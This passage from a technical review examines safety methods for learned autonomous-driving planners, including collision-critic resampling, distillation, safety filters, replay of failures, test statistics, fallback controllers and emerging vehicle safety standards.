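In rejection sampling, a critic predicts whether a proposed token will lead to a collision within about 2.5 seconds. If it predicts a collision, the planner draws again from the same probabilities. In candidate selection, the planner draws ten whole paths, discards those that collide and picks the remaining path that makes the most progress.

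CorrectionPlanner uses the collision critic too, but it adds each rejected token to the network's input, and the network calculates new probabilities before the next draw. It can make up to five corrections at each step. The collision rates in simulations built from two collections of recorded traffic were as follows:

| Method | Waymo (%) | nuPlan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, no correction | 2.21 | 2.39 |
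| Rejection sampling | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| Best of ten candidates | 2.14 | 2.37 |
| CorrectionPlanner | 1.68 | 2.04 |

Resampling barely helped because draws from the same distribution tend to resemble the rejected one. If 95% of the probability lies on tokens that lead to a collision, there is a 77% chance that five more draws will all fail. Feeding back the rejected tokens can shift probability to other tokens. When Guo and colleagues fed back only the latest rejected token, the Waymo collision rate was 2.01%, so including the earlier rejected tokens seems to matter.

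The critic's errors limit how well this approach can work. At the chosen setting, it detected 74% of coming collisions, and 32% of its alarms were false. A more sensitive setting detected 93% and cut the collision rate to 1.47%, but 79% of its alarms were false, and progress along the route fell from 94% to 78% of the recorded driver's. Much of the extra safety may come from driving more slowly.

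Drawing more paths helps even less if the model almost never generates a safe one. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this on 300 scenes with an inserted hazard, drawing 32 paths per scene from the version of ReCogDrive trained only to imitate recorded driving. Only four scenes (1.3%) produced a safe path with an above-average reward, and none of those four had a stationary car as the hazard. This measure could miss a safe path with a low reward, but a scorer using the same rewards probably wouldn't have picked that path either.

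### Distillation and regression to a single path

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to reproduce the output of a slower one, the teacher. Reddy and colleagues' student is trained to return the same finished path from neighbouring points along the teacher's denoising process, so it can skip most of the denoising passes. This cut planning time from 101 ms to 18 ms, even with 32 candidates. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during the teacher's planning time and 0.37 m during the student's.

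The student scored about the same as its teacher when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. In reactive traffic it scored slightly lower, with 82.13 against the teacher's 82.80 on the standard test and 67.34 against 69.22 on a harder one.

This student uses two passes and draws fresh noise between them, so its output is still random. With one pass, its driving score was 78.00 and its collision-avoidance score fell from 0.955 to 0.890. This result is weak evidence against one-step planners in general, because Reddy and colleagues trained the student for two passes. A one-step planner's output would also be random unless the engineer fixed its initial noise.

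Distillation can instead produce a deterministic policy that keeps only one of the teacher's high-value behaviours. Reddy and colleagues object that such a policy may discard another manoeuvre the car turns out to need, but they do not test this in their main driving comparison, which includes no such policy.

A simpler alternative is regression, which trains a network to return one path as close as possible to the recorded ones. It needs no random draw and only one pass through the network. PlanTF, which Reddy and colleagues class as a single-output planner, took 4.5 ms. Where the recorded drivers all did roughly the same thing, as in ordinary lane-following, the average of their paths is a good one.

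Ceresini and colleagues' results come close to testing the familiar objection about averaging left and right. If their network starts from zero and makes a single pass, the formula for flow matching implies that it returns the average of the recorded plans for that scene. With ten passes, the same network is still deterministic but can move towards one particular plan.

In 400 simulated drives on familiar types of road, the one-pass version collided in 9.25% of runs and the ten-pass version in 3.75%. The car stayed on the road throughout in 82% of runs with one pass and 94% with ten. Executed jerk fell from 2.13 m/s³ with one pass to 1.32 m/s³ with ten. These results support the case against averaging, though a network trained only for regression might estimate the average more accurately and drive better than the one-pass version.

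PlanTF also scored lower than DiffusionPlanner in reactive traffic, at 76.95 against 82.80 on the standard test. But the two planners differ in much more than how they produce a path, so regression may explain only part of the gap.

### Enforcing safety while the path forms

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) changes the path during generation instead of choosing among finished ones. At each pass, DiffusionPlanner estimates the finished path. A tracking controller then calculates how a car would follow it, and a filter lowers the car's speed wherever the gap to another vehicle would shrink too fast. The filter does not change the steering, so the car stays on roughly the path the model estimated. PC-Diffuser then adds noise to the corrected path and returns it to the model, which can adapt the rest of the plan to the correction.

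Ku and Lyu tested this on 68 nuPlan scenarios, chosen because the original planner had collided in all of them. PC-Diffuser cut the collision rate from 100% to 10.29%, or seven scenarios. Other methods of making the planner safer had collision rates of 74% to 89%, although those percentages fit a set of 70 scenarios rather than 68.

Selecting the scenarios this way exaggerates the improvement if the original planner draws fresh noise. Some of its collisions would then have been unlucky draws, and running it again would have given a rate below 100%. The high rates of the other methods suggest that luck explains only a small part of the drop. PC-Diffuser also raised the average driving score from 0.83 to 0.88 on the full test set, which doesn't have this selection problem.

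Most of the gain came from the filter itself. Applying it once, to the finished path, lowered the collision rate to 16.91%, and applying it at every pass lowered the rate by another 6.6 percentage points. Filtering once took 1.5 times as long as the original planner, and filtering at every pass took five times as long. The slower version produced only two plans a second, so a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 10 m between plans.

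The filter's guarantee is also limited. Ku and Lyu prove that a safe speed always exists, because stopping keeps the gap from shrinking. But their proof counts only the car's own movement, so it doesn't rule out another vehicle hitting the stopped car.

Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, argue against correcting unfinished paths at all, because the vehicle never executes them and each correction can give the network inputs unlike its training data. Correcting them is also slow, since a path of 80 points refined over ten passes can need 800 corrections. Their planner generates the path one time step at a time and corrects only the step the vehicle is about to take. They report that it plans faster and more safely than existing methods, but in navigation, racing and locomotion tasks rather than road traffic.

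### Why fine-tuning needs varied samples

Developers often train these planners on recorded driving first and then improve them with reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive's developers used a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each scene, the planner draws a group of paths, and a scoring program gives each one a reward. Training then makes a path more or less probable according to

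(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one path in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful path gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the planner learns nothing from the group. A planner with a fixed draw would produce eight identical paths, so it would never learn this way. This stage of training therefore needs random draws even if the planner will be deterministic in the car.

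The draws must also include good behaviour. If a safe path has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight contains one 0.8% of the time and a group of 32 contains one 3.2% of the time. In the 300 hazard scenes, only 26.3% of the groups of 32 had any difference in reward. Those differences often favoured the wrong path, because the reward came from simulating how the car would follow the plan. A plan that led into a pedestrian could earn a high reward if the simulated car happened to miss. Theodoridis and colleagues concluded that adding these scenes to the reinforcement learning would probably not teach ReCogDrive to brake, although they did not run that training.

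Guo and colleagues had a similar problem in training. Very few of the paths the planner drew were successfully corrected, so most earned negative rewards, which made training unstable. They describe replaying recorded drives as a common way to supply successful examples.

Theodoridis and colleagues instead trained ReCogDrive on examples of braking for hazards. For each hazard scene, they kept the recorded path but changed the speed so that the car braked at up to 8 m/s² and, where possible, stopped 1 m before the object. They mixed these examples with ordinary scenes and scenes in which the object stood safely to one side. After only 276 training updates, ReCogDrive braked far more often, and its score in ordinary driving hardly changed. They also tested it on real images of stationary vehicles, changing the car's recorded speed to put it on a collision course, and the share of safe plans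 rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

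## Testing, tracing failures and safeguards on the deployed controller

Fixing a planner's random draw makes its plans repeatable. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that this repeatability makes testing easier and failures easier to trace. The premise is true, but the advantage is modest, because engineers can also replay a random policy, and because a policy that always responds the same way to a given input can still respond very differently to the next one.

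### Replaying a failure

Suppose the lane-keeping car clips a kerb. If its policy is deterministic, an engineer can feed the logged input back into the network and get the same steering command. A stochastic policy will return a different command unless the engineer can also recover the random numbers it used. Computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. An engineer who knows the seed and how many numbers the computer had already drawn can reproduce the command.

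Logging the draws themselves is more robust than logging only the seed. If the controller skipped a draw on the road because a camera frame came late, but does not skip it in a replay from the seed, every later draw shifts by one place and the commands no longer match. The draws need little storage. Two four-byte draws, twenty times a second, take up 160 bytes a second, while one uncompressed full-HD camera produces about 124 million. A planner that draws 128 numbers for each plan adds only about 10,000 bytes a second.

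Replaying a failure takes mostly the same work whether the policy is deterministic or stochastic. The log must hold the exact input that reached the network, the contents of any memory the network keeps, and the software version. The replay must also use the same camera frames and add numbers in the same order. NVIDIA sells vehicle software, Halos OS, with a deterministic scheduler for predictable timing and a recorder for scenario data, and an engineer would want both features with either kind of policy.

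After reproducing a command, the engineer can look for its cause by changing the input, for example by deleting a shadow from the image, and seeing whether the command changes. A stochastic policy adds a step that a deterministic one doesn't need, because the crash may also have come from an unlucky draw. The engineer can check this by rerunning the last few seconds 1,000 times in a simulator, with new draws each time. If the car crashes in three of the reruns, the draw mattered a great deal, and if it crashes in 990, the noise had little to do with it.

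The log alone is not enough for such reruns, because once the car steers differently, the log no longer shows what its cameras would have seen. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded data to "stepping into a video replay", in which the surrounding traffic ignores what the car does. Waymo therefore relies on simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Even with a deterministic policy, engineers need such a simulator to find out whether a repair would have prevented the crash.

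### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a car completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most about 1 run in 1,000. For n clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the policy chose its actions. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need some 4,740 runs with no second failure to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

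Measuring the rate of rare harms takes far more evidence. To show that a serious event happens at most once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. Waymo had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, but it keeps retraining its models, so those miles do not all come from one policy.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, and only if the runs are independent. In a simulator that fixes the weather, traffic and sensor errors, a deterministic policy does the same thing every time, so 3,000 repeats of one scene count as one test. Repeats of a stochastic policy measure how often its noise causes a failure in that scene, but provide no evidence about other scenes. If a tester runs 300 scenes ten times each and the scene almost always decides the outcome, the runs count as closer to 300 independent tests than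 3,000, and the limit is closer to 1 in 100. With a deterministic policy, the tester can use all 3,000 runs on different scenes. On a real road, repeated runs differ for both kinds of policy.

Repairs are also easier to check with a deterministic policy. Suppose a stochastic policy fails 1% of the time in a certain scene. Without the logged draws, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, and another 300 clean runs after the repair to show that the rate is now below 1%. With a deterministic policy in a fixed simulator, one run reproduces the failure and one more shows whether the repair worked in that exact scene, though the car might still fail if the obstacle were 2 cm further left.

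Some tests avoid the random draws. The network in a typical stochastic policy returns the same mean and standard deviation whenever it gets the same input, so after a software update, an engineer can rerun a million logged inputs and compare the new outputs with the old ones, much as with a deterministic policy's commands.

### Small sensor errors, large changes of action

Testing a fixed response is most useful when similar inputs produce similar actions, because a result for one scene then holds for similar scenes. With the steering rule −0.6y − 0.3ψ, a 2 cm error in the measured offset changes the steering by only 0.012°. A neural network can be far more sensitive. If its steering changes by 30° per metre near some offset, the same error changes the command by 0.6°, twice the standard deviation of the action noise in the lane-keeping example. Sensor noise then makes the steering jitter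 just as action noise would, and setting ε to zero does not remove this jitter.

Greedy selection can make this worse. Suppose a policy gives braking a probability of 0.49 when an obstacle appears to be 20.1 m away and 0.51 when it appears to be 20.0 m away. A car that samples its actions brakes about half the time in both cases. A car that takes the most probable action brakes only in the second, so a sensor error of 10 cm can change whether it brakes.

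Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, measured how much sensor noise can worsen a learned policy's driving. They trained policies in a simulator on recorded traffic scenes, using several methods that limit expected harm. Each policy received 120 lidar-like distance readings with a range of 50 m, the road edges, the car's own motion and its route. They scored harm as 2 for each time step the car was in a collision and 2 for each time step it was off the road.

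They then added normally distributed noise to the distance readings and tested the policies on 500 scenes at each noise level. With clean readings, the policy trained with CPO (constrained policy optimization) had an average cost of about 2 per scene, equivalent to one bad time step. Its cost rose above 10 even at fairly low noise levels. A second CPO policy also received a prediction of how many steps remained until the next collision or road departure, up to 60 steps ahead. Its cost stayed below 3 at every noise level tested.

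Part of the difference came from the mean action. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the mean actions for clean and noisy versions of 100 inputs and found that the first policy's actions varied much more. The added prediction reduced this variance by 79.7 percentage points when the noise was 10% of the sensor scale, but by only 3.5 points when it was 1%, which is half a metre if the scale is linear. Steadier actions may therefore not explain the whole difference in cost.

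Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not say whether the cars in the cost test sampled their actions or used the mean, so we can't tell whether the rise from 2 to 10 reflects a deterministic policy. They also tested only normally distributed noise, whereas fog or a dirty sensor can distort many readings in the same direction. With clean readings, adding prediction lowered the CPO policy's success rate from 88% to 82%. Still, the results show that testing on clean inputs can badly overstate how safely a policy will drive with real sensors.

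### Bounds, rate limits and penalties

The simplest safeguards restrict the action. A bound limits its size, and a rate limit restricts how much it can change from one step to the next. Both apply to any policy because they constrain the action after the policy produces it.

A rate limit mostly stops fast noise. In this example, the steering can change by at most 0.3° per step at ten steps a second. With white noise of 0.3°, about half the changes between successive draws exceed the limit. With correlated noise of the same size and ρ = 0.9, only 2.5% do, even though the correlated noise moves the example car more than three times as far off line. The limit also slows deliberate steering, since an evasive steering change of 5° would take 1.7 seconds.

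A penalty in training can encourage smooth driving but cannot guarantee it. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a penalty with hard limits. They used PPO to train a cruise controller that damps stop-and-go waves on a motorway. Its acceleration had to stay between −3 and 1.5 m/s², and the reward charged for the square of the acceleration. A failsafe overrode the policy with full braking at 3 m/s² whenever

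gap / [(1 + 4/30) v + 1 − v_lead] ≤ 6 seconds

where v is the car's speed and v_lead the speed of the car in front. The formula exaggerates the car's own speed to leave a margin. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, it treats the gap as shrinking at 5 m/s, so the failsafe brakes at any gap below 30 m.

The reward also included a penalty of 0.6 for each training step in which the gap was so small that the failsafe had to brake, or so large that a second override had to speed the car up. The penalty for braking at the full 3 m/s² is 0.18 on the same scale. The reward therefore strongly favored keeping away from the failsafe over relying on it.

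The bound on braking can prevent the failsafe from stopping the car in time in an emergency. If the car in front brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m. A car following 30 m behind at the same speed has 86 m to stop, but at 3 m/s² it needs 150 m. A braking limit suited to gentle driving is therefore too low for this case, even if the failsafe reacts at once. Lichtlé and colleagues add a further explicit safety layer when they deploy the controller on a vehicle.

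### The smallest change that keeps the car safe

A safety filter overrides the policy only when necessary, and changes its action as little as possible. To build one, an engineer first needs a condition that the car can keep satisfying. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes a state that is safe now from one that can stay safe. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 m away has not hit anything yet. But if it can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so no controller can prevent the crash.

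Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the car's speed and B its hardest braking. The stopping distance is v²/(2B), so the car can stay safe as long as its margin

h = d − v²/(2B)

is not negative. Policies that learn to brake from rewards and penalties can miss this boundary. Hao and colleagues trained five methods on a braking task and tested each from the same 15 combinations of distance and speed. Three of them broke the stopping condition from at least one starting point. Of the two that passed, one had an average cost 39% above the optimum. The other, their own method, came within about 1%.

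A filter enforces the condition directly. If the policy proposes an acceleration a, the filter finds the acceleration u that minimises (u − a)² while keeping the margin from going negative after the next step. For a step of T seconds, this requires

d − vT − uT²/2 − (v + uT)²/(2B) ≥ 0

The first three terms give the new distance, and the last is the new stopping distance. While the car moves forward, the left side falls as u rises, so there is a largest permitted acceleration. The filter passes any proposed acceleration up to this limit and replaces any higher one with the limit.

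Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 27 m from the obstacle, with B = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s. The policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². The left side is then 27 − 2.005 − 25.25, or about −0.26 m, so the proposal fails. With u = 0 it is 27 − 2 − 25, which is exactly zero, so the filter replaces 1 with 0 and the car stays at 20 m/s. After 0.1 s the car is 25 m from the obstacle, and the only permitted action is full braking.

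Making the smallest change at each step can therefore produce a very abrupt stop. The rule in SOAR-Flow is gentler. If the margin h may fall by at most 20% per step, a car at a steady 20 m/s, which loses 2 m of margin per step, has to start braking once h drops below 10 m. This happens 35 m from the obstacle, and the braking is light at first.

The filter's guarantee is the same for fixed and random policies because it covers any action the policy proposes. Where a filter works, it removes much of the danger that the safety argument's first premise attributes to action noise. But it also changes the noise. Suppose the policy's mean acceleration equals the largest permitted value and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The filter reduces draws above the limit to the limit and leaves those below it unchanged, so the average acceleration falls 0.4 m/s² below the limit. This keeps the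 car slightly further from the obstacle but makes the ride rougher. Testers should therefore run the policy and the filter together, since the filter can change both the average action and its spread.

### What the filter takes for granted

In the braking example, the car stops exactly at the obstacle if the filter's figures are right. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 12 m/s despite full braking from 25 m away. If the brakes are as strong as expected but respond 0.3 seconds late, the car hits at nearly 10 m/s. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 1 m, the car hits at 4 m/s.

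Engineers can add a margin for such errors. One formula that Esmaeili and colleagues use sets it at √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the accepted probability of breaking the condition. For ε = 0.001, that is 31.6 standard deviations, so a distance sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m would need a margin of 9.5 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 3.1 standard deviations are enough, or 0.93 m. The formula gives a much larger margin because it holds for any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. An engineer who uses the smaller margin assumes that extreme errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies.

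In traffic, a safeguard also relies on assumptions about other drivers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe following distance as the gap that avoids a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can, allowing for reaction time. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the one behind reacts after 0.5 seconds, the gap has to be 10 m. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead, the gap has to be 15 m.

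No distance margin helps if the sensors miss the obstacle, and a filter that shares its sensors with the policy would usually miss it too. Yan and colleagues took the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, so their experiments test the driving decisions without the errors of a real camera or radar.

Esmaeili and colleagues also object that filters of this type can lower performance through frequent short-sighted corrections, and that the vehicle can settle in an unwanted state. For example, if a policy keeps steering straight at a parked van and the filter can only brake, the car stops behind the van and stays there. They propose learning a safe controller as well and blending its commands with the policy's, using a single number to set the share of each at every moment. If the policy steers 2° left, the safe controller steers 1° right, and the policy's share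 is 70%, the car steers 1.1° left. They tested this in a simulation of a linear system, which is far simpler than traffic.

The amount of computation a correction needs can matter too. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that methods which intervene on unsafe actions typically need accurate models and can require a lot of computation. PC-Diffuser, for example, produced only two plans a second.

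### Independent checks and fallback controllers

If the preferred plan is unsafe, a fallback controller can take over completely. Mobileye, which makes driving systems for carmakers, has a primary system and a fallback system that each make a prediction, such as where the lane is, and a guardian that checks whether the primary system's prediction is valid. The vehicle uses the primary system's prediction if it passes this check and the fallback system's prediction otherwise.

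By Mobileye's theorem, if each part fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combined error is of order ε². A wrong answer requires at least two failures. Either the primary fails and the guardian wrongly accepts its answer, or only one of them fails, the vehicle switches to the fallback, and the fallback is wrong too. Adding up these cases gives an error probability of at most 3ε² − 2ε³, the same bound as for a majority vote among three systems. With ε = 0.001, that is about 3 errors in a million decisions.

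The result depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If the guardian also fails in 10% of the cases in which the primary fails, for example because the same glare blinds both, the combined error is about 1 in 10,000, more than thirty times as high as with independent failures. Separate sensors and different methods of calculation may therefore help more than improving any single part.

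Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* describes how Mobileye distinguishes errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track from rare "black swans" that they can't easily predict or reproduce, for which it relies on redundancy. Switching off action noise would make a black swan reproducible only if engineers already had the input that caused it. In May 2026, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for driverless operation within set conditions, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety*.

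Waymo also uses a separate onboard validation layer to verify the trajectories its generative model produces before the car follows them (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). These checks can run while the car is driving because the model also represents the scene as objects and road elements. In its 2026 post, Waymo says the layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop".

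Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not a simple list of rules. In the 2025 account, the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the onboard layer depends on those signals, one misreading of the scene could affect both the plan and the check. Waymo does not report in either post how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous plans it misses.

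Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, do not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start over rivals such as Tesla and Wayve. The company's driving experience gives Thirumalai's claim some weight, but it has published no comparison in these posts that outsiders could use to check it.

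In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA pairs the Alpamayo driving model, whose paths vary with the initial random draw, with "independent safety checks". NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that stay within defined bounds. A diagram in its product brief shows either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan going to the vehicle's controls. Engineers can test the rules in such a design exhaustively, or at least repeatably, even if the planner is not deterministic.

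Switching to a fallback controller can itself disturb the car. If the policy is accelerating at 1 m/s² and the fallback brakes at 3 m/s², the command changes by 4 m/s² in one step. Yan and colleagues cite such jumps as a reason to avoid switching between very different controllers. They instead use up to 11 learned networks and a distance-based rule that activates the ones needed. This smooths the transitions, but networks trained in the same way may share weaknesses, and a fallback is most useful when its failures differ from the policy's.

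### What standards and rules require

Montenegro and colleagues did not name the standards that they say stochastic policies typically fail to meet. ISO 26262 is a standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) write that classical validation falls short of its requirements when planners use learned or heuristic methods, because such planners are opaque and hard to verify. They propose an independent supervisor that meets the standard's safety rating and monitors a planner that cannot meet it. Removing action noise would not solve this problem, since a deterministic network with millions of weights is just as opaque as a stochastic one.

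ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a system failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. The Driving Vision News report describes it as the method for eliminating unreasonable risks of this kind. Two newer documents, UL 4600 on the safety case for autonomous products and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, have a wider scope. Their scope alone does not rule out random actions, so an engineer who cites them against a stochastic policy should point to a specific clause.

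A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that it explains the system and how it was developed and validated, and includes the test results. For a controller with random actions, the developer would have to explain why the randomness is there, how large it can get and which tests included it. If a policy learned with noise but is deployed without it, the developer would need test results for the noiseless version.

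The UN's new rules on automated driving follow the same approach. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which sets provisions for approving vehicles, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law.

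GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed technical regulation, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March that they rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' session report. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric". Such rules do not in themselves require the same input to produce the same action, but the manufacturer must show that the whole system is safe, which could be harder if the tests cannot separate the effect of the policy from that of its random draws.

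Simulation results need separate evidence that the simulation is accurate. Even three thousand perfectly repeatable runs are poor evidence if the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones. The draft guidance of May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how to establish that a simulation is credible, without adding new obligations.

The rules' provisions on data are the most relevant to replay. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft technical regulation requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data about the driving system's performance. Negotiators were still amending the recording specifications for Regulation No. 185 in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A recording of what the car did may not be enough to reproduce the controller's decisions. To do that, a manufacturer also has to keep the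 controller's inputs, its software version and any random draws.
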